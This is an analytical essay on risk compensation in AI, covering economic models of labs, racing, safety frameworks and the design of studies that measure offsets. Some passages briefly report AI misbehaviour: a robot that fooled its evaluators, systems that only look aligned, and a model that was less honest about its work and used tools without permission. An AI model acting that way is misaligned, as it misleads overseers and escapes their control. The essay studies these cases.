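Few large companies seem to have published much about their attitude to AI risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and estimates that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledge no AI risk at all. Almost none of the companies examined mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, and the sample left out several leading developers that were not listed. Still, a typical operator has not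 stated a risk target with which its behaviour could be compared.

### Trammell's model

The economist Philip Trammell asked how an AI developer, or lab, should respond when other people make its system safer. In the model in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), a system either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. S is the amount of safety work, which the lab takes as given. C is how capable the system is and how widely the lab deploys it, which the lab chooses. The formula for the chance of survival is

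P = exp(-C/S)

The lab gets a payoff of C + k if everyone survives and 0 if they don't, where k is how much the lab values life without AI relative to a catastrophe. If k is positive, the lab would rather have no AI than a catastrophe.

The lab wants to maximise P × (C + k). A small increase in C raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S, for each unit of C. The lab should stop when these are equal, which gives C = S - k. If S is less than k, it should deploy nothing. Otherwise, the chance of survival is

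P = exp(-1 + k/S)

| Safety work, S | P if k = -1 | P if k = 0 | P if k = 1 | P if k = 1 and C can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

When k is 0, safety work has no effect on survival. The chance of survival depends only on the ratio of C to S, so if S doubles, the lab can double C at the same risk. Doubling C also doubles the payoff, whatever the ratio, so the best ratio stays the same. This is the logarithmic case from the economic account of driving, in which more use exactly cancels a safety gain. The result also holds without the exponential formula. If the chance of survival is 1 - C²/S and k is 0, the lab chooses a two-thirds chance of survival whatever the value of S.

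When k is 1, more safety work raises the risk of catastrophe. At S = 1, the lab deploys nothing and the risk is zero. At S = 2, it chooses C = 1 and the risk is 39%. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3 and the risk is 53%. If the lab had kept C at 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 would have cut the risk from 39% to 22%, so f is about -1.8 for this doubling.

The lab becomes bolder because the life without AI that it has to protect makes up a smaller share of its payoff, falling from half at S = 2 to a quarter at S = 4. The lab is still better off by its own measure, since its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.9.

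A ceiling on C restores the benefit of safety work. In the last column, the lab reaches the ceiling at S = 4 and can't respond to further safety gains by deploying more, so the chance of survival rises from 0.47 to 0.69 and then 0.83. Trammell compares this to flying. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Safety work made mass air travel possible. Further improvements then made each flight much safer, because airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly.

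Trammell expects this pattern, in which safety first falls and then rises, to be typical. He doubts the turn would be as abrupt as in the table, since a lab near its ceiling would probably still respond a little. In the model, the lab also responds immediately. In reality, it may need months or years to build something more dangerous, and people are safer in the meantime.

The result also depends on the kind of safety work. Trammell recommends work that makes a system close to release much safer but does less for a more powerful system that the lab is holding back. The lab then has less reason to move on to the more powerful one. He leaves out the possibility that a lab does less safety work of its own because outsiders are doing more, which would increase the offset.

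### Are labs holding back?

One reader of Trammell's post replied that the effect occurs only if labs are showing "meaningful restraint", meaning that they do far less than they would if safety were no concern. The reader did not think labs were holding back that much. If they are already close to the ceiling on C, safety work keeps its benefit.

Trammell largely agreed about the present, and said he didn't know whether risk compensation was a big problem for AI. But he thought restraint might well become more common. If a future system offered enormous benefits along with a large risk, a lab might hold back considerably, and safety work could then change its decision.

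That reply was reasonable in 2024, but there is now more evidence of restraint. In August 2026, OpenAI overhauled its safety controls as its models reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company had paused its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error) and had not said when it would resume. The pause means that safety concerns affected what the company did, but not that it was far below its ceiling.

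Operators in high-stakes fields may be more cautious. An essay on AI as "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that safety is a major reason such fields adopt AI slowly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced data for the next improvement. This is compensation in the broad sense, since safety gains led to more exposure, but it is also how a useful technology moves from testing into use.

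The reader's second objection was that if labs do become cautious, the most dangerous one will probably be the one that most underestimates the risk. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how dangerous systems are, which could restrain that lab. Trammell's model can't include this benefit because it has only one lab.

### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. It considers how a developer's decision to release an AI system depends on alignment, the extent to which the system acts as its developer intended. Even a selfish developer won't release a badly aligned system. If the system is very well aligned, the developer releases it and society is mostly safe. A "dangerous valley" lies between these extremes, where release is in the developer's interest but not in society's.

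Suppose that releasing the system would earn the developer $100 million and be worth $200 million to society as a whole. A catastrophe would cost the developer $1 billion and society $10 billion. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but release benefits society only if the chance is below 2%. Alignment work that lowers the chance from 15% to 5% therefore makes society worse off, because it leads the developer to release a system with an expected cost to society of $500 million and a benefit of $200 million. If further work lowers the chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to $100 million and society gains.

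The developer in this example has a limit on risk rather than a target level that it tries to restore, and the alignment work brings the system below that limit. Because there was no harm before the release, f is also undefined for the first step.

Safety work is still worth doing despite the valley, but the valley is a reason to worry about stopping halfway. Guest and colleagues think alignment work is extremely valuable. They suggest licences, so that a regulator can block a release that benefits only the developer, and better security, so that reckless groups can't steal a model and release it.

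A developer can fall into the valley even if it judges the risk correctly. Guest and colleagues discuss mistaken confidence separately, as a "false sense of security". In one experiment, researchers tried to train a robot to grasp objects, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people evaluating it. A developer could similarly release a misaligned system because training has made it look aligned.

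They also suggest that Microsoft may have helped the world by failing to fix its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, before release. Existing techniques could probably have made the chatbot less blatantly misaligned, but might not have worked on more powerful systems. Its bad behaviour did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. Sydney's effect resembles that of the scare that may have made Swedish roads safer in 1967, and the extra caution could fade in the same way.

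### Racing labs

Competition gives a developer another reason to trade safety for capability. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and several colleagues have studied this in a series of models. They assume that developers can often make a system safer by accepting worse performance. After a safety breakthrough, a developer that fears losing the race may keep the same level of safety and give up less performance to get it. According to GovAI's *Political Science and International Relations* page, Trager and four colleagues built a web app in 2022 for exploring whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems.

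The answer depends on who is racing and what they must give up for safety. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both, and varies how much each state knows, how much performance it must give up for safety, and how hostile the two are. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can make AI more or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing. Under many assumptions, a government does better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more cautious one won't give up as much safety to keep up.

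Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the offset using a model in which three labs race to build an AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab is more likely to win a commercial prize if it finishes earlier, but takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates. At the start, each lab spends half of its computing power on making its models more capable. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

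The table shows what happens when safety research becomes more or less productive. The values of f follow from Gan's figures.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep the same speed | Risk after labs respond | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 85.7% | 89.1% | 0.32 |
| 25% higher | 63.0% | 66.1% | -0.26 |
| 50% higher | 51.1% | 59.1% | -0.33 |
| Twice as high | 31.6% | 44.0% | -0.29 |

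When safety research improves, the labs speed up, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. They probably don't cancel more because they are already going so fast. In the second row, they raise the share of computing power spent on capability from 50% to 61% but reach the end only about a month sooner.

The first row is harder to reconcile with a target level of risk. Labs with such a target would slow down when safety research gets worse. In Gan's model, labs speed up instead, to the maximum of 95% of their computing power, because a month's delay no longer improves safety enough to justify falling behind. The same labs also speed up when safety research gets better.

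These figures come from assumptions, not measurements of real labs. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the labs would start at 50%. With a starting risk of 25%, competition for the prize explains much less of the danger. The model is mainly useful for showing that rivalry alone can produce an offset.

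It also suggests that one cautious developer achieves little. If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6%. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the audits could reduce risk, but that the labs would still have as much reason to race.

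In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. The researchers varied the maximum risk and asked whether participants responded mainly to that risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. If real developers behave like this, one could start taking more risks after a safety improvement simply because a rival had overtaken it.

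### Are safety frameworks fixed targets?

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it requires such safeguards during development too. If the company kept this standard fixed and always released the most capable model that met it, better safeguards would lead to more capable models and the remaining risk would stay the same, as Wilde predicts.

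But the standard only sets a maximum level of risk. It can stop the company from releasing a model that is too dangerous, but it doesn't require the company to build something riskier when a model is safer than the standard requires. Any pressure to take more risk has to come from customers, investors or competitors. The standard is also hard to compare between models, because "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. OpenAI could tolerate more risk from one model than from the last without changing its framework.

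OpenAI also revised its safety framework in April 2025, having written most of the original in December 2023. It stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The new version also said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as quoted in Fortune.

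That clause lets OpenAI's target level of risk depend on what its competitors do. A reckless competitor could lead OpenAI to accept more risk even if OpenAI's own models hadn't changed. But the clause only permits this adjustment, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has made one.

The changes in August 2026 seem to have gone the other way. eWeek reports that OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously and set new requirements for safe development. A company that rewrites its rules just as its models reach the top threshold could be tightening the rules or loosening them to accommodate the models. OpenAI's pause in training suggests that it was tightening them, at least at first.

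Governments now set some of the requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI continues to revise its *Preparedness Framework* separately, and says that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Of the two, OpenAI can freely change only the *Preparedness Framework*.

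One company's revisions show that a written threshold isn't necessarily a stable target, but they can't show how developers in general behave.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

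This is good evidence that a safety standard can hold back a more capable product, but weak evidence for risk homeostasis. OpenAI became more careful when the model was less safe, as any company with a minimum standard would. Wilde's theory also predicts that OpenAI would take more risk if a model turned out safer than it needed to be, and this case does not show that.

However, the case weakens the reply that labs hold back too little for Trammell's effect to matter. If a lab withholds a model over safety concerns, a safety improvement can allow its release. If OpenAI had found a way to make GPT-6.1 Astra as honest as its predecessor, it would presumably have released the model, and users would have given it longer tasks with less supervision. How much this matters depends on how long the restraint lasts. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) records that OpenAI released a later model,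 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation may have delayed a more capable system by only a month or two.

It is also unclear how much harm the cancellation prevented. Suppose that GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused harm in 3 of every 1,000 tasks, compared with 2 for its predecessor. If everyone kept using the predecessor, cancelling the release would prevent one harm per 1,000 tasks. But if a fifth of users moved to a competitor's model that causes harm in 8 of every 1,000, the average would be 3.2, slightly worse than if OpenAI had released Astra. Nobody has published the real figures, and the cancellation could easily have either reduced or increased harm.

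### Less review by plan in Utah

Operators can also plan in advance to reduce their oversight. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the stages:

| Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|
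| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

This looks like the AI user who stops checking as a system proves reliable, except that the state approved the schedule beforehand. Between the stages, people gain better evidence of how safe the system already was, even if it hasn't become any safer.

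The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the mistakes are. If physicians find no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Physicians can therefore find a common fault in the early stages but could easily miss one that affects 1 patient in 1,000, and finding it from a small weekly sample might take years.

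The pilot also limits the harm from such a fault by letting the system choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. The offset would be more worrying if the state allowed riskier drugs under the same light review because the system had a good record with acne cream. Each mistake could then do much more damage, even if mistakes were no more common.

The schedule also differs from a thermostat because each reported stage reduces review. An operator keeping risk at a target would tighten its checks again if mistakes became more common, and would decide when to loosen them based on the mistakes it had found, not on reaching its 500th patient.

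A complete record of the system's mistakes wouldn't show whether the pilot increases harm, because that also depends on what care patients would otherwise have received. Some would have seen a doctor, who also makes mistakes, and others would have gone untreated or bought something unsuitable. Suppose the system makes a harmful choice for 10 patients in 1,000 and doctors do so for 8. If physicians catch half of the system's mistakes in the first stage and almost none in the last, harm rises from 5 patients in 1,000 to nearly 10. Under the lighter review, patients then fare slightly worse than they would at an ordinary visit, but perhaps better than if they had waited months for an appointment.

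## How to test for cancellation in an AI deployment

Measuring how much of a safety gain behaviour has cancelled requires comparing people who received the improvement with similar people who didn't, so records from a single deployment, such as the Utah pilot, aren't enough. According to *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, researchers can determine f only after a change has taken effect, "and usually with great difficulty". The task is easier for AI operators than for road authorities, because operators can give different users different versions of a system during a gradual release and log much of what those users do.

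### Four predictions that could fail

For AI, harm per unit of time can mean harm per user-hour. A user-hour is one hour of one person's work with the system, however many agents that person runs. An operator could then check four predictions of risk homeostasis.

| Prediction of risk homeostasis | Does partial compensation predict it too? |
|---|---|
| Harm per user-hour returns to its old level, whatever the size of the safety gain | No. Part of the gain should last |
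| Harm also returns to its old level after the system gets worse | Only the direction. Users should take more care, but harm should stay above its old level |
| Harm settles at a new level when mistakes become more or less costly to the user | Yes |
| A target measured before the fix predicts each user's harm after it | Only the ranking. Bolder users should have more harm than cautious ones, but less than they had before |

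One case of full cancellation could be a coincidence, so the operator should test fixes of different sizes. For full cancellation, users would have to double their unreviewed work after a fix that removes half the failures and increase it fivefold after one that removes 80%. A user with the a·ln(v) benefit curve from the economic account would make both increases without trying to keep risk constant. The operator should therefore repeat the test with other kinds of work, where the value of extra use may fall faster or more slowly.

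If an operator switches to a less reliable model to save money, it could test for cancellation by choosing at random which teams switch first. No responsible operator would make a live system more dangerous just to run an experiment.

The prediction about the cost of mistakes can't distinguish the two theories, and it gives only the direction of the change, not its size. Jackson argued that nobody can calculate how far the target should move when accidents become more expensive, because the gains from taking risks also matter. Suppose that driving ten seconds faster earned one of his simulator drivers 50 cents and caused one extra accident. The driver would break even if an accident cost 50 cents but lose $1.50 if it cost $2, so the best level of risk would differ. A purely technical fix gives a more exact test, because risk homeostasis then predicts no lasting change in harm. Changing the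 cost of mistakes is still a useful check, because if users ignore the change, a constant level of harm probably comes from habit or inattention rather than a target level of risk.

As Hoyes et al. point out, before-and-after studies of a local safety measure can't show whether people have a target level of risk. The operator has to measure the target separately from the harm it is supposed to explain, to avoid the circularity that critics found in Wilde's theory. It could let users choose between settings of the old system, each with a stated failure rate and time saving, and then have them work under the setting they chose. If a user accepts 2 harms per 100 hours but refuses 3, Wilde's theory predicts that her rate will still end up between 2 and 3 after the fix.

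### Measuring the intrinsic gain

The operator can estimate the intrinsic gain by running the old and new systems on the same tasks. It should sample these from the work that users gave the old system, because users may already have changed what work they give the new one. Each system should attempt every task several times, since an AI agent may succeed once and fail the next time. People who don't know which system did the work should then grade each mistake by how much harm it would cause.

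Counting mistakes isn't enough, because users normally catch some of them. Suppose the old system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 actions, and users always catch the 6 obvious ones but never the 4 subtle ones. The new system makes only the 4 subtle mistakes. Mistakes have fallen by 60% and users check exactly as before, but harm hasn't changed. An operator that took 60% as the intrinsic gain would calculate an f of -1 and wrongly conclude that users had cancelled all of it.

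To avoid this error, the operator could mix work from both systems and ask users to check it without telling them which system produced which piece. The intrinsic gain is the fall in harm from the mistakes users miss. Users might check more carefully than usual because they know it is a test, so comparing how much they catch in the test with records of how much they ordinarily catch would help.

### Four groups of users

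The operator next randomly assigns users to four groups. Two groups get the safer system and two keep the unchanged one. In each pair, the operator tells one group that its system is safer and tells the other group nothing.

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem in trials of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), drugs that protect people against HIV. In a blinded trial, nobody knows who has the real drug, so both groups should behave alike. The usual comparisons therefore can't measure risk compensation, as Dunn and Glidden (2015) explain in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*. An open trial, in which people know what they are taking, measures the combined effect of the drug and any change in behaviour.

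In one blinded trial, Marcus and colleagues compared 553 people who thought they had the drug with 223 who thought they had a placebo. They found no sign of risk compensation, but their analysis left out 1,429 people who hadn't guessed, and the two groups of guessers differed from the start. Randomly assigning information about protection avoids this problem. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV*, a study of men and women in Cape Town, recommends doing so in future research on risk compensation.

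PROUD, an open trial of PrEP, shows that a randomised comparison can be informative even without four groups. It gave 275 people the drug immediately and 269 after a year. Among people who did not have HIV when they joined, 3 in the immediate group and 20 in the deferred group became infected, and the infection rate was 86% lower with immediate access. No drug can prevent more than 100% of infections, so this estimate implies an f no lower than -0.14. Because the numbers were small, f could have been as low as about -0.5, but full cancellation is very hard to reconcile with the result.

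In this invented example of the four-group study, the intrinsic gain is 50%.

| System | Did the operator say it was safer? | Harms per 1,000 user-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No | 20 |
| Safer | No | 12 |
| Unchanged | Yes | 26 |
| Safer | Yes | 15 |

Each comparison answers a different question:

- **Safer against unchanged, with no announcement (12 against 20).** This gives the effect of the fix together with anything users learn from experience. Harm falls by 40%, so f is -0.2.
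- **Announcement against none, with the unchanged system (26 against 20).** This isolates the effect of belief. Harm rises by 30%, and f is undefined because there was no safety gain.
- **Announcement against none, with the safer system (15 against 12).** This shows how much of the gain people give up because of the announcement.
- **Safer with an announcement against unchanged without one (15 against 20).** This is the effect of a publicised release. Harm falls by 25%, so f is -0.5.

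If Wilde is right, all four groups should eventually return to 20, except any users who never notice a real improvement. The operator therefore needs to ask a sample of each group how often they think the system fails.

The announcement also helps to show how people adjust. Drivers in the simulator run by Hoyes et al. changed their behaviour within ten minutes, but they may have seen the danger immediately or learned of it from collisions and near misses. An AI user who is told about a fix can respond on the first day, while one who isn't told has to learn from using the system.

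Some users will hear about the fix anyway, from colleagues or the developer's publicity. The same problem arose in *Decrease in sexual risk behaviours after early initiation of antiretroviral therapy*, which followed people in an HIV treatment trial in Côte d'Ivoire. The researchers at first gave participants no specific information about the treatment's effect on transmission, but didn't know whether participants had learned of it elsewhere. Asking users about their beliefs at the end of an AI study would show how many had heard about the fix.

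### Telling users the truth

Telling people that an unchanged system is safer would be a lie, and some of them might get hurt because they believed it. The operator can avoid lying by sending both informed groups the same true message. For example, it could give the safer system to nine in ten of the people in these groups and write, "Nine in ten people who receive this message have a version that makes half as many mistakes." Recipients should then expect 45% fewer mistakes on average, close to the 50% they would expect if told that they definitely had the safer version.

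The disadvantage is that few people would get both the message and the unchanged system, so it would take longer to observe enough harms in that group. Even odds would make the two informed groups the same size, but people who got the message would then have reason to expect only a 25% fall.

A true message can still make people careless, so the study should cover only work in which the operator can reverse mistakes, such as editing backed-up files. Someone independent should watch the results and stop the study if harm rises too far. For more dangerous work, the operator should use a training environment. Hunter and colleagues recommend this for reliance drills that could cause harm before anyone could stop them. They also recommend explaining a drill's purpose to users afterwards, so that they don't start rejecting good advice.

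Users should agree to take part, knowing that some versions are more reliable than others, but that knowledge may make them all more careful. *Sexual behaviour, changes in sexual behaviour and associated factors among women*, a study in Tanzania, notes that most HIV prevention trials can't measure the effect of taking part because they have no comparison group outside the trial. An AI operator could at least compare participants' usage with its ordinary usage records.

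Keeping some users on a less safe version also needs a justification. An operator that can't upgrade everyone at once has one, since choosing the order at random leaves users no worse off overall. But if the old version has a serious fault and a fix is ready for everyone, the operator should release the fix and end the comparison. Medical researchers face a similar limit. *Do Women Using Long-Acting Reversible Contraception Reduce Condom Use?* says they can't ethically withhold a contraceptive, even temporarily, where it is part of normal care.

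### Waiting for behaviour to settle

The operator should record exposure, checking and harm in all four groups. It should measure behaviour and harm over the same period, which the Munich researchers did not do.

Logs can record that a user opened a file but not whether she read it. To measure checking properly, the operator could run a few reliance drills, planting harmless mistakes at the same rate in every group. Hunter and colleagues suggest using both minor and obvious mistakes when it is unclear how serious a mistake must be for missing it to matter.

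Users can also respond by changing how they do a job. Hoyes et al. explain that under Wilde's theory, people may adjust their driving, switch to another form of transport or stay at home. An AI user might likewise switch tools or do the work by hand. A programmer who trusts a safer agent may give it database changes that she used to make herself. Her own mistakes in that work then disappear, so counting only the agent's mistakes would exaggerate the offset. The operator should count the harm from the whole job, whether a person or a tool did the work.

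Before the study begins, the operator should decide what counts as settled behaviour. It might treat behaviour as settled once exposure and checking have changed by less than 5% over two months in every group, and calculate f only from harms after that point. Hoyes et al. suggest that adaptation on the roads may be slow simply because feedback is slow. If so, AI users might adapt within weeks to mistakes they see every day, but take years to adapt to mistakes they see once a year.

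### How many harms the study needs

Suppose that two groups have equal exposure, measured in user-hours, and that R is the harm rate in the safer group divided by the rate in the unchanged group. For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the 5% significance level, the study needs this many harms in the unchanged group:

harms needed = 7.84 × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

If the unchanged group has n harms, the safer group should have about nR, and the standard error of ln R is √(1/n + 1/(nR)). For 80% power, ln R has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives n = 7.84(1 + 1/R)/(ln R)², where 7.84 is 2.8 squared.

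| Intrinsic gain | f | R | Harms needed in the unchanged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 49 |
| 50% | -0.5 | 0.75 | 221 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.90 | about 1,490 |
| 10% | -0.5 | 0.95 | about 6,120 |

*Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates*, a table from a handbook on field trials in tropical medicine, uses a slightly different formula and gives almost the same answers, 47 for a halving and 1,490 for a 10% cut.

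An operator should therefore study a large fix if it can. If the unchanged system causes 20 harms per 1,000 user-hours, observing 221 harms takes about 11,000 user-hours, or three weeks of full-time work by 100 people. If harms are a hundred times rarer, observing the same number takes 1.1 million user-hours, or about a month of full-time work by 7,000 people. The other groups need similar amounts of time.

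As with the Munich taxis, the lack of a significant difference wouldn't prove full cancellation, so the operator should state in advance the smallest surviving gain that would matter. If users cancel all of a 50% gain, about 190 harms in each group would give an 80% chance of ruling out that half the gain remains.

Now suppose the study finds 200 harms in the unchanged group and 150 in the safer one, again with an intrinsic gain of 50%. The actual gain is 25%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 39%, so f is -0.5, with an interval from -0.85 to -0.21. This would be good evidence of partial compensation, because the interval for f excludes both no response and full cancellation. But if the intrinsic gain could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, f could range from about -0.88 to -0.02.

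These calculations treat harms as independent, which they may not be. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* notes that one event may change the rate of later ones in the same person. An AI user who has just lost a file may well be careful for a while. Some users will also be consistently much more careless than others.

*Misspecification of at‐risk periods and distributional assumptions in estimating COPD exacerbation rates* (Law, Sweeting and colleagues, 2016) allows for differences between patients with a chronic lung disease by giving each patient a separate underlying rate of flare-ups. Suppose that AI users' underlying rates of harm have a standard deviation as large as their mean, and that the average user of the unchanged system has two harms during the study. Detecting a halving of the harm rate then takes about 114 harms in the unchanged group, instead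 of the 49 needed if all users had the same underlying rate. If hardly anyone has more than one harm, differences between users increase the number needed very little.

A study can be too small if its planners ignore how much the number of events varies. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* describes a trial whose planners calculated that they needed at least 222 patients. Accounting for how much the number of asthma attacks varied would have more than doubled that figure.

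The operator must also decide which hours to count. In a trial that Law and colleagues reanalysed, patients taking an antibiotic had 39% fewer flare-ups over the whole study period, but 46% fewer when the researchers excluded time spent recovering from an earlier flare-up. If an operator suspends an agent for a week after an incident, users can't cause harm with it, so those hours shouldn't count. But if a user chooses to do the work by hand for a week, that choice is part of the response, and the hours should count.

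### Near misses

Some harms are too rare for any operator to collect enough of them. If the unchanged group has one a year, collecting 49 would take 49 years. A study could instead count near misses, which are mistakes that could have caused harm but didn't, perhaps because someone caught them or a backup existed. If there are 100 near misses for every harm, the study could finish about 100 times sooner.

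Counts of near misses depend on how hard people look for them. The PROUD trial used other sexually transmitted infections as a sign of risky behaviour. Doctors found bacterial infections in 57% of people with immediate access to PrEP and 50% of those who had to wait. But Dunn and Glidden report that the evidence of a difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests each person had.

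In an AI study, users who check less will find fewer near misses, so they may seem safer. The operator should therefore have independent reviewers examine the same share of actions, chosen at random, in every group.

Even a complete count of near misses can mislead, because good checking turns harms into near misses. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and its users catch 90, so there are 90 near misses and 10 harms. A fix cuts the mistakes to 50, but the users relax and catch only 30. Near misses have fallen by two-thirds, but harms have doubled to 20, so f is -3. Counting all the mistakes and the share that users catch would reveal the problem.

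Near misses are also a poor guide to harms with a different cause. If an agent stops putting files in the wrong folder, we learn little about whether it might leak a password. A fix that removes mostly minor mistakes may also change the ratio of near misses to harms.

PrEP has no direct effect on some infections, so an increase in them would point to riskier behaviour. An AI operator could likewise track a type of mistake that its fix doesn't affect. If a new version writes better code but is no better at addressing emails, and more emails start going to the wrong people, users are probably sending more emails through it or checking them less.

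### Where AI users differ from drivers

Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working, but AI users may not notice that a system has improved, which makes the offset smaller. The average across all users can then understate the response of those who do notice. If f is -0.8 for the half of users who notice and 0 for the rest, the average is -0.4.

*Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) argues that many studies mistakenly include people who didn't perceive any change in their risk. Using British data on injuries to cyclists and pedestrians after a seat-belt law, it estimates that including them made the compensation effect look about half as large as it was. The average across everyone is still the right figure for current harm, but compensation could grow as more people learn of the improvement.

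Comparing the users who noticed with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who notice may be more attentive in general. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) dealt with a similar problem in Dakar. Offering women a referral for PrEP increased its use by only 34.5 percentage points, and those who took it may have differed from those who didn't. The study therefore used the random assignment to referral to estimate the effect of taking the drug. An AI operator could use its random announcements in the same way to estimate the effect of believing that a system is safer.

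Toh and colleagues found no evidence of riskier behaviour, but they could include only 308 of the 500 women and relied on the women's own accounts. They note that risk compensation seems more evident in recent PrEP studies, perhaps because more people now know how well the drug works.

Unlike a driver, an AI user may not bear the harm from the system's mistakes. This makes the offset smaller if users were not holding back before the fix, but the offset can be much larger if the fix protects only the user.

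Suppose that in every 1,000 actions, an agent makes one mistake that harms its user and one that harms a customer. At 100 unreviewed actions a day, this causes 0.2 harms a day. A fix halves only the mistakes that harm the user, who then allows 150 unreviewed actions a day. The user's harm falls from 0.1 to 0.075 a day, but the customers' harm rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Total harm therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.225 a day, and f is -1.5.

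Unlike drivers, who can choose to go faster, users may also have no control over the settings that affect risk. An employee, for example, may not be able to remove an approval step. This makes the users' own offset smaller, but the total offset can be larger if the employer removes the step for 1,000 people at once. A study that assigns individual users to groups would miss this response, because the employer's decision would affect all the groups alike. To measure it, a developer would have to randomly assign whole organisations, and would probably need many of them because each makes only one decision.

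Drivers usually know when they have crashed, but AI users may never learn that the system failed. An agent might introduce a security flaw that nobody finds for years, or give a customer bad advice that the customer never reports. Users who overestimate the system then have no reason to correct themselves, so the offset can be larger and last longer than Wilde's theory predicts.

Cancellation can also be impossible to measure from ordinary reports. Suppose a system causes 20 harms a month and users discover 16 of them. A fix should halve the harm, but users then give the system twice as much work, so it still causes 20 harms a month. They also check its work less and discover only 8 of them. Reported harm has halved, so f appears to be 0 when it is actually -1.

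Developers may replace an AI system long before its users have adapted to it. The offset then looks smaller than it would eventually become, and its long-term size can be impossible to measure. Suppose that users have a fixed target level of harm, that a new version halves the failure rate every three months, and that users close half of the gap to their old level of harm before the next version arrives. Harm would end up swinging between one-third and two-thirds of its old level for as long as the improvements continued. These users would seem to compensate only partially, but harm would return to its old level if the improvements stopped. The operator could test this by keeping some users on one version for longer, though those users would miss any later safety improvements.

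Unlike a road accident, a large enough AI catastrophe might happen only once and leave nobody able to adjust. Its absence is weak evidence of safety, but people might still take it as a reason to relax. The offset for such an event is unmeasurable from outcomes. Detecting a halving of the risk would take about 49 catastrophes in the unchanged group, and if there were none in a million user-hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million user-hours. In a training environment, an operator could measure how much dangerous work people delegate and how many planted failures they catch, but it couldn't reliably estimate f from those figures without knowing how often a missed failure would lead to catastrophe.
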